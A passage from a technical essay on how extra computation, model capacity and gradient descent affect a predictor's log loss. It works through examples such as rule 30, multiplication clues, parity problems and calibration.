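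In a further experiment with rule 54, networks had to predict the row 64 steps ahead, and some also had to predict intermediate rows. With small budgets, networks that wrote out every fourth row did worse than those that predicted the final row directly. Above a certain budget, their combined program length and loss suddenly dropped below that of the direct networks, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself. Writing out rows eight or more steps apart brought no advantage. Predicting intermediate rows can therefore turn a gradual benefit from extra computation into an abrupt one.

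Direction matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on pairs of rows separated by eight steps of rule 30. Some models predicted the earlier row first and then the later one, and others did the reverse. In Shannon's theory the order makes no difference, because

H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y)

The models that went forwards reached this minimum, but those that went backwards still had a gap as the rows grew longer. Finzi and colleagues prove that such a gap must exist for any one-way function that maps each input to a different output of the same length. For inputs of length n, the gap exceeds any fixed multiple of log n once n is large enough.

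Rule 30 is only believed to be one-way, and little about it has been proved. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) asked for a proof that the automaton's centre column never becomes periodic. The evidence at the time was that the column had not become periodic in the first billion steps.

### Telling the two apart

The loss curve for rule 30 is flat, like the one for coin tosses. In both cases a calibrated model predicts 0.5 and never improves, so we can't tell from its loss or calibration whether it lacks facts or computation. Finding out requires examining where the data come from or finding a predictor that does better.

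In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells and asked models to predict the result with the first h cells of the starting row hidden, for h between 0 and 5. The loss eventually settled at h bits, the entropy of the hidden cells, and no further training could lower it because the models lacked those facts. The loss above h bits was due to missing computation, and training removed it, using compute that grew exponentially with h. The researchers think the models may have learned to try all 2^h ways of filling in the hidden cells and to discard those that conflicted with the output so far.

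The experimenters knew h, so they knew the lowest loss a model could reach. Nobody knows this minimum for ordinary text, and a model's loss may stop falling well above it.

The two parts can be separated in a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from a limited number of measurements and attaches a variance to each estimate. The exact calculation takes too much computation for large data sets, so statisticians approximate it, usually without accounting for the error this adds. In *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes* (2022), Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues developed approximations whose variance is the sum of one part due to finite data and another due to finite computation. They proved that the total is a tight worst-case bound on the squared error, and modelling the computational part improved predictions on benchmark data. Their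 proofs rely on the mathematics of Gaussian processes, so they don't give a similar breakdown for a language model.

### Four hard cases

Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it with a hand. The outcome is settled, but a predictor whose input includes only the fact that a coin has landed still has one bit of irreducible entropy, because that input doesn't determine the outcome. If the input also included a high-speed recording of the toss, the recording and the laws of motion might determine the result, and some of that bit would then be due to missing computation.

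The Lorenz equations are a standard example of chaos. They contain no randomness, but a small difference between two starting points grows by a factor of e in each *Lyapunov time*. A measurement of the starting point therefore loses log₂ e, or about 1.44, bits of information about the present state in each Lyapunov time. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the state 30 Lyapunov times ahead, from starting values given to 10 bits. Over that time, about 43 bits are lost. The model's loss was nearly the same as that of a model given no starting values, but it did learn the butterfly-shaped region where the system spends its time and how often the system visits each part.

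Whether such a model lacks facts or computation depends on the system's true starting point. If that point had further digits that were left out of the input, the model lacks facts and would need roughly 43 more bits of precision. If the system started at exactly the rounded values, the input determines the answer, and a sufficiently precise simulation would find it.

A short program can compute any digit of pi, so the digit's irreducible entropy is zero. A predictor that does no calculation can give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 0.1, which is well calibrated as far as anyone can tell and has a log loss of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. A laptop can remove this loss in moments for a position chosen at random from the first million, but no computer could do so for one chosen from the first 10^100. In both cases, a calculation that stops before it reaches the digit gives no known clue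 to it, so the loss falls only when the calculation is complete.

The question has to come from a pool of many positions, because a program for one fixed position could simply contain the right digit. Storing that digit would take only a few bits and give a loss of zero, so the V-entropy and the time-bounded entropy of a single fixed answer are both essentially zero. The two definitions measure how hard a kind of question is, not how hard one question is by itself.

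In the basic form of RSA, the encrypted text and the public key together determine the original message, so an eavesdropper who cannot read it is missing only computation. With a *one-time pad*, the sender combines the message with a random key of the same length, used only once. Every message of that length is equally compatible with the encrypted text, so the eavesdropper is missing facts that no amount of computation can supply.

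Facts can also replace computation. An RSA private key is only a few thousand bits long, and with it the eavesdropper could decrypt the message almost immediately. The public key determines the private key, so the private key adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it replaces a calculation that nobody can carry out. This creates a problem for the formal definitions when thousands of messages use the same pair of keys. The program P* could then contain the private key, which would make the time-bounded entropy close to zero even though no eavesdropper could find that program. The pseudorandom-generator theorem avoids this problem because the seed is random, so no fixed program can contain it.

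A better algorithm can let a predictor work out a message that it previously couldn't, even with the same input and the same amount of computation. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies say that there is no immediate threat to the public and have not published their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much less computation an attack now needs.

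## How much does one more step of computation lower the loss?

Finishing the multiplication removes all of predictor B's 0.722 bits of loss. Most steps don't eliminate the loss. They may remove only part of the entropy, lose information the predictor already had, or leave it overconfident.

### The marginal reward

Let S be the predictor's output before a step and S′ its output afterwards, and write M(S) for the miscalibration term E[D(F‖S)]. The expected loss is M(S) + H(Y|S) before the step and M(S′) + H(Y|S′) after it. Suppose the step keeps everything that S indicated about the answer, so that someone who has S′ would learn nothing more about Y from S. Then H(Y|S′) equals H(Y|S,S′), and the refinement term falls by I(Y;S′|S). Subtracting the second loss from the first gives

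fall in expected loss = I(Y;S′|S) + M(S) − M(S′)

The first term on the right is the *information gain* of the step, which is never negative. If the predictor is calibrated before and after the step, the reward equals the information gain. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado derive this case for boosting, a method that builds a predictor by adding simple models one at a time. In practice, boosting only approximates this case, because each added model is limited in form and the resulting predictor may be miscalibrated.

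The old output doesn't have to be recoverable from the new one. When D answers yes, its answer doesn't show which way the clue pointed, but anyone who has the right answer doesn't need the clue.

Other steps do discard something useful. Imagine a hasty predictor that rushes through the multiplication and gets the right answer 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the clue's. It then forgets the clue and puts 0.9 on its result. Someone who kept both would find that they agree on 74% of questions, where the shared answer is right 97.3% of the time. On the rest, the calculation is right 69.2% of the time. The entropy remaining with both is 0.364 bits, so the calculation adds 0.358 bits to what the clue provides. The hasty predictor is left with H(0.9) = 0.469 bits, because forgetting the clue costs it 0.105. In general,

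fall in the refinement term = I(Y;S′|S) − I(Y;S|S′)

where the last term is the information that the step throws away. If this is larger than the information gain, extra computation makes even a calibrated predictor worse. Replacing the clue with a slower method that is right only 70% of the time would raise B's loss from 0.722 to 0.881 bits.

Recalibrating between steps can have the same effect if it maps different outputs to the same value, so recalibrating at every stage is not necessarily an improvement, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado warn.

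### A single question and the average

Information gain is an average over questions. On one question, the loss falls by log₂(s′/s), where s and s′ are the probabilities given to the actual answer before and after the step. If the step lowers that probability, this value is negative and the loss rises. Going from A to B lowers the loss by 0.678 bits on the 80% of questions where the clue is right and raises it by 1.322 bits on the other 20%, for an average reduction of 0.278 bits.

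The question about 4,817 × 9,236 is among the fifth for which the clue is misleading, so following the clue raises the loss from 1 bit to 2.322 bits. Finishing the calculation lowers it to zero.

A step can also leave a predictor less certain on some questions. Suppose B obtains a second rough clue that is right 80% of the time and errs independently of the first. The clues agree on 68% of questions, where B's probability rises to 0.941. They conflict on the other 32%, where it returns to 0.5 and the entropy rises from 0.722 to 1 bit. The average entropy falls to 0.539 bits, so the information gain is 0.182 bits.

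Becoming less certain still lowers the expected loss when the clues conflict. Each answer is right half the time on those questions, so staying at 0.8 would give an average loss of 1.322 bits, and moving to 0.5 reduces it by 0.322 bits. Whenever a calibrated forecast moves from s to s′, the expected reduction in loss given the new forecast is D(s′‖s), which is never negative. The information gain is the average of this divergence.

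The second clue does not change B's average forecast, since 0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8. If a predictor is calibrated and keeps its information, the expected change in its forecast at the next step is zero, because any predictable change should already be in the current forecast. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that a step lowers the Brier score by the average squared change in the forecast. The step from A to B changes every forecast by 0.3, so it lowers the score by 0.09.

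### When more thought raises the loss

Now suppose that the hasty predictor puts 0.999 on its result instead of 0.9. It is still right 90% of the time, so its expected loss is

0.9 × 0.0014 + 0.1 × 9.966 = 0.998 bits

B's log loss is only 0.722 bits, although it does less work than the hasty predictor and is right only 80% of the time. The hasty predictor is more accurate than B, but its log loss is close to that of A, which never looks at the question.

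In the formula for the reward, the refinement term falls by 0.253 bits, from 0.722 to 0.469. The miscalibration term rises from 0 to 0.529, so the loss goes up by 0.276 bits overall. Relabelling 0.999 as 0.9 would remove the miscalibration and make the hasty predictor better than B.

A little overconfidence would not have cancelled the benefit of the extra computation. The hasty predictor has a lower average loss than B as long as it assigns its answer a probability below about 99.3%. Above that, each halving of the probability it gives the other answer adds almost 0.1 bits to its average loss.

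### Increasing returns

The first clue lowers the loss by 0.278 bits, and finishing the calculation lowers it by another 0.722. The returns increase because finishing the calculation settles the answer, which the clue only suggested. With repeated rough clues, the returns diminish from 0.278 bits for the first clue to 0.182 for the second, because the second partly repeats information from the first.

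Parity is an extreme case of increasing returns. Suppose a predictor reads three random bits, one per step, to determine whether they contain an odd number of 1s. After two bits, both answers are still equally likely, so the first two steps don't lower the loss. The third lowers it from one bit to zero.

This matters when computation is penalized. Suppose the total loss is the log loss plus 0.3 bits for each step, and that getting the clue and finishing the calculation take one step each. The clue alone lowers the log loss by 0.278 bits, which is less than the penalty, so a rule based only on the next step would stop immediately, with a total loss of 1 bit. Taking both steps removes all the log loss and leaves a total of 0.6 bits. Once the first step was done, the same rule would lead to the second.

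Researchers who study how a program should choose its computations have known about this problem since the 1980s. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald valued each step of a game search as if it were the last. They showed that this assumption is "untenable in general", but their program still soundly beat a standard search method at Othello while examining significantly fewer positions.

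*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) calls the one-step rule "myopic" and proves that whenever it chooses to compute, the best possible policy would too. The rule can therefore stop too early but never too late. The paper also proves that stopping is right if the myopic rule would stop in every situation that further computation could lead to. The multiplication example doesn't meet this condition, because the rule would continue if it had the clue. These theorems are about choosing between actions, but the reasoning also applies to log loss, since choosing a probability to report is a decision too.

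Something similar can happen while a network is learning a procedure. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that models gradually built up internal features while still performing poorly, then suddenly mastered the whole task. The study distinguishes this from "grokking", in which a model memorises its training examples long before it finds a general method. Here the models performed poorly even on the training data until the sudden improvement, so the loss barely reflected their earlier progress.

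### What thinking is worth to a decision

A better probability lowers log loss whether or not anyone acts on it, but in Russell and Wefald's 1991 theory, computation is worth only what it contributes to a decision. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in the decision from performing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. A related definition in *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (1989) is closer to forecasting, because it derives a computation's value from the probabilities that a reasoner might hold afterwards.

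The two ways of valuing computation can give different values for the same step. Suppose someone must answer yes or no to a multiplication question and gets one point for being right. The table shows the benefit of each step, without subtracting anything for the computation used.

| Step | Fall in expected log loss | Rise in expected points |
|---|---|---|
| First clue | 0.278 bits | 0.30 |
| Second, independent clue after the first | 0.182 bits | 0 |
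| Full calculation after the first clue | 0.722 bits | 0.20 |

The second clue never gives the person a reason to change the answer. If it agrees with the first, the choice stays the same, and if it conflicts, both answers are equally likely. The second clue still improves the forecast, so it lowers log loss on average. Finishing the calculation is worth more than the first clue under log loss, but less when only the points matter.

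A third independent clue could break the ties, which would raise the expected score by 0.32 × 0.3 = 0.096 points, but only for someone who already had the second clue. Hay and colleagues say the myopic rule tends to stop too early because changing one's mind often takes more than one computation.

Every useful change in a probability lowers log loss, because log loss adds up the losses from many decisions. In each decision, a person acts only if the probability of yes is at least some threshold c. Failing to act when the answer is yes gives a loss of 1 − c, and acting when it is no gives a loss of c. If each decision has weight 1/(c(1 − c)), the total over all thresholds between 0 and 1 is the log loss, apart from a constant that converts nats to bits. A move from 0.8 to 0.941 changes the decision for everyone whose threshold lies between those values. The weights are largest near 0 and 1,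 which is why unjustified near-certainty raises log loss so much.

Hay and colleagues also prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each computation. Under log loss, perfect information about a multiplication question is worth 1 bit, so if the penalty is 0.3 bits per step, the best policy takes at most 3.3 steps on average.

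The limit applies to the average, so a single problem can take far longer. In one of their examples, a person chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. Each simulation of the second option doubles or halves the odds that it is the better one. If the penalty for each simulation is small enough, the best policy is to continue as long as the numbers of successes and failures differ by no more than one. This could take any number of steps, although long runs are exponentially less likely.

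As the penalty per step approaches zero, the bound grows without limit. Plain log loss doesn't penalize computation, so any step that lowers the loss overall is worth taking as long as the predictor has capacity for it.

### Rare questions and the implicit price

Training minimises the average loss over everything in the training data. If multiplication questions make up one in a thousand of all questions, finishing them instead of following the clue lowers the average loss by 0.722/1,000, or about 0.0007 bits. A small improvement that saves 0.01 bits on a tenth of all questions is worth more, at 0.001 bits. (How strongly the training gradient pushes towards either improvement is a separate matter.)

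In a model of fixed size, different kinds of question compete for the same parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what the model has learned. A procedure for multiplication takes up parameters that could otherwise improve predictions elsewhere, so a gain of 0.0007 bits may not be worth the parameters it uses. Questions don't compete for arithmetic in this way, because a standard transformer does about the same amount for every token and can't shift any from easy tokens to hard ones.

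Let fᵢ be the frequency of questions of type i, cᵢ the capacity devoted to them and Lᵢ(cᵢ) the resulting loss per question. The best allocation minimises the sum of fᵢLᵢ(cᵢ) for a fixed total capacity. If capacity can move in small amounts with diminishing returns, every type that receives some must satisfy

fᵢ × (fall in Lᵢ per extra unit of capacity) = λ

with the same λ for all of them. Otherwise, moving a unit from a type with a lower value to one with a higher value would reduce the average loss. λ is the *implicit price* of capacity, the reduction in loss that the last unit brings wherever it is used.

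A skill that can only be learned whole is worth learning only if it lowers the loss by more than the same capacity would elsewhere. Finishing the multiplication saves 0.0007 bits, so if that capacity would save more elsewhere, the predictor with the lowest average loss keeps hedging on multiplication with a probability of 0.8, however long it trains.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, studied this competition by mixing invented biographies into ordinary web text. They compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, who chooses items by their value per unit of space. If a fact comes up with frequency f, each bit of capacity used to store it lowers the average loss by f bits. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + A·M^(−α), an extra bit of capacity used for web text lowers the loss by about Aα·M^(−(α+1)), as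 long as facts make up only a small share of the data. A fact is worth storing only if f is higher than this, so the threshold frequency is proportional to

1/M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.283 from the loss on web text and measured 1.152 in their experiments. With the measured exponent, doubling a model's size lets it learn facts that are about 2.2 times rarer.

Longer training did not overcome the threshold. In one run, biographies made up 20% of the data for a model with 70 million parameters. By the end, the model had trained on each biography about 3,000 times, but its recall was still close to zero. Removing some of the biographies helped more. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers kept a random half, so that each remaining biography appeared more often, accuracy rose to 37%. When they kept 62.5%,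 accuracy was nearly zero.

Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds when models learned to calculate the slope of a line between two points. The tradeoff behind these thresholds therefore seems to apply to simple procedures as well as facts, though they did not test more complex reasoning. They also expect thresholds to be harder to see in real collections of text, where some items are much easier to learn than others.

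### Which skills come first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply the weighting by frequency to everything a language model learns. They suppose that prediction depends on many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called *quanta*, each of which a model either has or lacks. If a fraction pₖ of predictions uses skill k, and having it lowers the loss on each of those from b to a, then learning it lowers the average loss by

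pₖ(b − a)

If every skill reduces the loss by the same amount per use and takes the same capacity, the best order to learn them is from most to least frequent. Michaud and colleagues also assume that frequencies follow a power law, with pₖ proportional to k^(−(α+1)). After a model learns n skills, the loss it could still remove is then roughly proportional to n^(−α), which matches the smooth curves researchers see when they train larger models. They measured an α of about 0.083 for the Pythia family of language models. At that value, a model would need to learn about 4,200 times as many skills to halve the remaining removable loss.

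A test of the idea used an artificial data set with 500 parity problems of varying frequency. Each problem was to compute the parity of its own fixed set of three bits out of 100. Small networks learned the problems roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. The theory predicted that a problem ten times rarer would take ten times as long to learn, but the measured relationship implies about 6.5 times as long.

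Evidence from real language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Either most tokens depend on several skills, or learning doesn't happen in discrete steps. Michaud and colleagues call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption. They also tried to identify skills by grouping tokens on which a small model's gradients were similar. Group sizes fell as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the 1.08 they expected, but they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

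Ranking skills by frequency alone can give the wrong order if they differ in how much they lower the loss or how much capacity they need. Finishing a multiplication lowers the loss by 0.722 bits on one question in a thousand, an average of about 0.0007 bits per question. Another skill might come up ten times as often but lower the loss by only 0.05 bits each time, an average of 0.0005 bits. If both need the same capacity, the rarer skill should come first.

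Skills can also depend on each other. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the original model for treating their contributions as independent and additive. Long multiplication, for example, uses addition, so learning addition helps with more than addition problems. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) summarises work in which language models learned component tasks before composite ones, and in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill. A rare skill may therefore take little extra computation to learn once a model has learned the common skills it is built from.

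The original model also tends to underestimate how fast loss falls with more training steps, although it predicts the effect of adding parameters well. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "domino" model of the learning order, in which loss falls at the same rate with training steps as with parameters. The domino model seems to fit published results better, but the paper does not present it as a full description of scaling.

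The number of parameters and examples a network needs to learn a skill also depends on its architecture. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li et al., 2026) extends the quantization model to skills that an architecture can't express compactly. A network may approximate such a skill with something like a large lookup table, which takes more parameters and examples, or learning the skill may lower the loss by less. Transformers have this difficulty with tasks that require many sequential updates, such as simulating rule 30.

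Merrill and colleagues compared a transformer, whose attention layers look back over earlier tokens, with a hybrid that replaces three-quarters of those layers with recurrent layers, which update a running state token by token. At 7 billion parameters, the hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens. As their theory predicted, the hybrid used data more efficiently, with no clear difference in the exponents of the scaling curves. They also found no clear difference in the loss that the two designs would approach with unlimited parameters and data. This fits better with transformers needing more data to learn the same skills than with their being unable to learn them.

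## How much training gradient does a calibrated hedge leave?

Finishing the multiplication would lower predictor B's loss by 0.722 bits per question, but training never compares B with D. Neural networks learn by *gradient descent*, which calculates how the average loss would change if each parameter moved slightly from its current value, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient is the slope of the loss at B, and it can be close to zero even when the difference in loss between B and D is large.

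### The slope of log loss

A network that answers yes/no questions usually computes a number z, the *logit*, and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of ln 4, about 1.386, gives 0.8. If Y is 1 when the answer is yes and 0 when it is no, the log loss in nats is

loss = ln(1 + e^z) − Yz

The derivative of the first term is p, so the slope of the loss with respect to the logit is

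p − Y

This is the residual, Y − p, with its sign reversed. When B gives yes a probability of 0.8 and the answer is yes, the residual is 0.2, and raising the logit lowers the loss at 0.2 nats per unit. When the answer is no, the residual is −0.8, and lowering the logit lowers the loss four times as fast. A language model has one logit for each possible next token, and the same formula applies to each.

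A network can't adjust the logit for each question separately. Moving one parameter shifts the logits for many questions at once, by amounts that depend on the input x. Let h(x) be this pattern of shifts, or *feature*. Moving the logit from z to z + t·h(x) changes the average loss, for small t, at the rate

−E[(Y − p)h(x)]

Each parameter has its own h, so the gradient is a list of these averages. A parameter has a non-zero slope only if the product of its feature and the residual has a non-zero average.

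### What calibration rules out

Among questions to which a calibrated predictor gives the same p, the average of Y is p, so the average residual is zero. If h depends on p alone, it is constant within each such group, and

E[(Y − p)h(p)] = 0

B's loss therefore has no slope towards more or less confidence across all its forecasts, but C's does. Let h be +1 when C favours yes and −1 when it favours no. The average product of h and the outcome minus the forecast is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.95 = −0.15, so the loss falls as C becomes less confident.

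For B, a slope remains only along features that vary among questions with the same output and correlate with the answer among those questions. Let Q again be the true probability of yes given the whole input. Since Q is the average of Y for each input, the rate of change equals −E[(Q − p)h]. If the network had a parameter with h = Q − p, increasing it would lower the loss at the rate E[(Q − p)²]. For a calibrated predictor, this is the grouping term of the Brier score, which is 0.16 for B. So whenever the grouping term is positive, some function of the input would provide a slope, but the network may have no parameter whose feature resembles that function.

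Single examples can be misleading because predictor A always gives 0.5, so its residual is +0.5 or −0.5 and its gradient with respect to the logit is never zero on any one question. Over many questions, the contributions along an irrelevant feature cancel out. If h is always +1 or −1, the average gradient over a batch of n questions still has random noise of about 0.5/√n. Detecting a true slope of size b above this noise takes roughly (0.5/b)² examples.

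### From slope to saving

How much can the loss fall along a feature with a given slope? The derivative of p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is therefore the curvature of the loss. Write b for E[(Y − p)h] and a for E[p(1 − p)h²]. For a small step t,

change in average loss ≈ −tb + t²a/2

The best step is t = b/a, which gives the *second-order estimate*

saving ≈ E[(Y − p)h]² / (2E[p(1 − p)h²]) nats

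For the step from A to B, let h be +1 when the rounding clue suggests yes and −1 when it suggests no. Then b = 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, and a = 0.25. The estimate is 0.09/0.5 = 0.18 nats, or 0.26 bits, close to the true value of 0.278 bits. The suggested step of 1.2 would raise the probability on the favoured answer to 0.769, slightly below 0.8.

The same calculation works for steps that start from B, where a is 0.16. In each case h is the new result, written as +1 or −1.

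| Start | New feature | b | Estimated saving | True saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | clue, right 80% of the time | 0.300 | 0.26 bits | 0.278 bits |
| B | second independent clue, right 80% of the time | 0.192 | 0.17 bits | 0.182 bits |
| B | hasty multiplication, right 90% of the time, keeping the clue | 0.256 | 0.30 bits | 0.358 bits |
| B | finished multiplication | 0.320 | 0.46 bits | 0.722 bits |

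The estimate is least accurate for the finished multiplication, because the best step there is infinitely long. The saving is always at least 2b²/E[h²] nats, because the curvature p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4.

These slopes assume that the network already computes the feature and only has to start using it. For a fixed feature, log loss is a convex function of the step, so if the slope along that feature is zero, no step along it can lower the loss. A large saving can coexist with a zero slope only because the network first has to build a feature it lacks.

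### A circuit with no output weight

Suppose part of a network computes u(x; w), where w stands for its inner weights, and passes the result to the logit through an output weight v:

z = z₀ + v·u(x; w)

The slopes with respect to the two kinds of weight are

- output weight: −E[(Y − p)u]
- inner weights: −v·E[(Y − p)·∂u/∂w]

If v is zero, the slope for every inner weight is also zero, but the output weight can still have a nonzero slope. If the circuit already multiplies correctly, b is 0.32 and v starts to grow immediately. But if the circuit is half-built and its result is uncorrelated with B's residual, both slopes are zero. Gradient descent then leaves the circuit unchanged, however much completing and connecting it would reduce the loss.

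This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to enlarge a network during training without disturbing what it has learned. Giving the new neurons zero output weights keeps the network's answers unchanged but cuts off the gradient to their incoming weights. *GradMax* (Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2022) instead sets the incoming weights to zero and chooses the output weights that make the gradient on the incoming weights as large as possible. In tests where a small network grew while learning to imitate a fixed one, this gave a lower training loss than adding neurons at random. The new gradient still depends on how the error correlates with what earlier layers compute, so the method can't create a gradient where there is no such correlation.

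In practice, weights start small rather than at exactly zero, but long chains of small weights have nearly the same effect. Suppose that a feature with b = 0.3 affects the logit only through the product of m weights, all equal to 0.01. The slope for each weight is 0.3 times the product of the others:

- m = 1: 0.3
- m = 2: 0.003
- m = 4: 0.0000003

If we measure training time as the number of steps times the step size, two weights take about 8 units to grow from 0.01 to 0.1, while four weights take about 16,500, even though the saving at the end is the same.

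### Parity problems

Small weights explain a slow start for a useful feature. In parity problems, almost no feature is useful until the computation is complete.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, chose a random subset of d input bits and trained a network to tell whether that subset contained an odd or even number of 1s. The network was wide enough to represent any such parity function. Learning became harder as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

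If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the parity is the product of the bits in the subset. When the inputs are uniformly random, the product over any other subset agrees with the parity exactly half the time. A circuit that multiplies all but one of the relevant bits is therefore no more correlated with the parity than one that uses none of them.

The same reasoning covers features that are not parities. There are 2^d parities of d bits, all uncorrelated. If a feature h has an average h² of 1, its squared correlations with the parities add up to 1 (Parseval's theorem), so they average 1/2^d. With 30 bits, the typical correlation with the correct parity is about 1/32,768. The residual at p = 0.5 is half the size of the ±1 answer, so the typical slope is about 0.000015. The second-order estimate of the reduction in loss is then about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, whereas knowing the parity would reduce it by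 a full bit (0.69 nats). Detecting the slope would take about a billion examples.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any fixed parameters, the variance of the gradient across possible target parities is at most G²/2^d, where G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its parameters. The bound holds for every architecture and for several losses, including log loss, so a bigger network doesn't remove the problem unless it makes G enormous. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the result to any regular loss and to other large families of nearly unrelated functions, unless the input distribution is carefully tuned.

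The multiplication questions are much easier in this respect, because a partial calculation already gives some information about the answer. Suppose the question is whether 4,817 × 9,236 is above 44.3 million. Rounding both numbers to two significant figures gives 4,800 × 9,200 = 44,160,000, and so the wrong answer, but rounding to three gives 4,820 × 9,240 = 44,536,800, and the right one. A network can therefore improve its estimate one digit at a time and get a gradient at each stage.

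### Small subsets and hidden progress

Parity becomes learnable when only a few bits matter. Thirty bits have about a billion subsets, but only 4,060 of those contain exactly three bits, so the typical correlation with a three-bit parity can be as high as 1/64.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on parities of two, three or four bits out of up to 30. With a suitable learning rate, every main configuration solved every problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. For k relevant bits out of n, the number of steps on these small problems grew roughly as n^k, up to constant factors in the exponent. In most cases, the loss barely moved for a long time and then fell suddenly.

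While the loss was flat, the networks' weights moved steadily away from their starting values. The networks were not guessing subsets until one worked, because random guessing would sometimes succeed early, and Barak and colleagues saw no successes near the start in a million runs. How long a run took depended mainly on its starting weights, not on which examples it used.

A single neuron shows where the slope comes from. Suppose that it adds up 51 bits, each +1 or −1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The label is the product of bits 1 and 2, and the loss simply rewards agreement between output and label. The gradient for the weight on bit 1 is then, apart from its sign, the average of

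label × bit 1 × (1 if the sum is positive, otherwise 0)

The label times bit 1 is bit 2, which is slightly more likely to be +1 when the sum is positive, so the average for bit 1 is about 0.056. The label times an irrelevant bit is a product of three different bits, which depends far less on the sum, so the average has a magnitude of only 0.001. The relevant weights therefore stand out in the first gradient, although the neuron can't yet predict the label.

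Barak and colleagues call this difference a *Fourier gap*. For an even number k of relevant bits, it shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), so finding the bits from the first gradient takes roughly n^(k−1) examples. Their proofs for ordinary networks need very large batches and special starting weights. Their experiments also succeeded with ordinary starting weights and, in most configurations, with one example at a time.

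Flat regions can cause trouble even when there are no dead ends. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, study tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs in stages up a tree. They prove that if such a network can represent the target exactly, then from any imperfect setting of its weights there is a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. They then examine the parity of all n bits at a setting where every weight is 1/2. There the network gives both answers 0.5 on every input, which is predictor A's hedge. Moving the weights a small distance r away from this point can lower the squared loss by at most a constant times

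r^(n/2 + 1)

For 32 bits and r = 0.1, the power is 10⁻¹⁷. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had blamed uninformative gradients rather than such flat points, but both explanations can hold. Their theorem compares many possible targets at any one setting of the weights, while Furman and colleagues show how flat the loss is around one setting for one target.

### Calibration as a local optimum

Post-processing can lower a predictor's log loss unless the predictor is already perfectly calibrated. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to Foster and Vohra in 1998. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves an approximate version for simple post-processing rules, which is more relevant to real networks.

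For log loss, their rules shift each logit z by an amount η(z). The shift can be at most 4 in either direction and can't change faster than z itself. Let G be the most that such a rule can lower the expected loss, in nats. Let K be the largest correlation between the residual and any function of the logit that stays between −1 and 1 and changes by at most 1/4 per unit. K is then a measure of miscalibration, and

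2K² ≤ G ≤ 4K

The lower bound is the guaranteed minimum saving, 2b²/E[h²]. The upper bound follows from convexity, because the saving can't exceed the initial slope times the length of the step. For post-processing, a small slope therefore means a small saving, and being calibrated is nearly the same as having no simple rule that would usefully improve the predictions.

Błasiok and colleagues stress that this condition differs from having a zero gradient. Their example uses logistic regression, which makes the logit a straight-line function of the input. Half the cases have the answer no and inputs spread evenly from −3 to 1. The other half have the answer yes and inputs spread evenly from −1 to 3. Both answers are equally common between −1 and 1, but the best logistic regression gives yes a probability of about 0.81 for inputs just below 1. It is miscalibrated even though its gradient is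 zero, because it has no parameter that could bend the line. A calibrated model can also have a large gradient, as B would if its network computed the exact product and left it unused.

Deep networks can adjust their outputs with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that a well-trained network would already include any improvement this easy to make, which may explain why many large networks are calibrated. They describe the part of this argument about gradient descent as informal and speculative. The argument also covers only adjustments based on the output alone, which can't help B.

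The restriction to simple rules also matters. Suppose a predictor gives 0.49 whenever the answer is yes and 0.51 whenever it is no. It is very close to calibrated on a smooth measure such as K, but someone who acts on the answer with the higher predicted probability will always be wrong, and would always be right if the two outputs were swapped. Gopalan and colleagues prove that this kind of near-calibration gives no useful guarantee for some proper losses, and that adding a little random noise to the outputs restores a weaker guarantee.

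### Multicalibration

A stronger condition covers features of the input as well. A predictor is *multicalibrated* for a class of functions c(x, p), with values between −1 and 1, if

|E[(Y − p)c(x, p)]| ≤ γ

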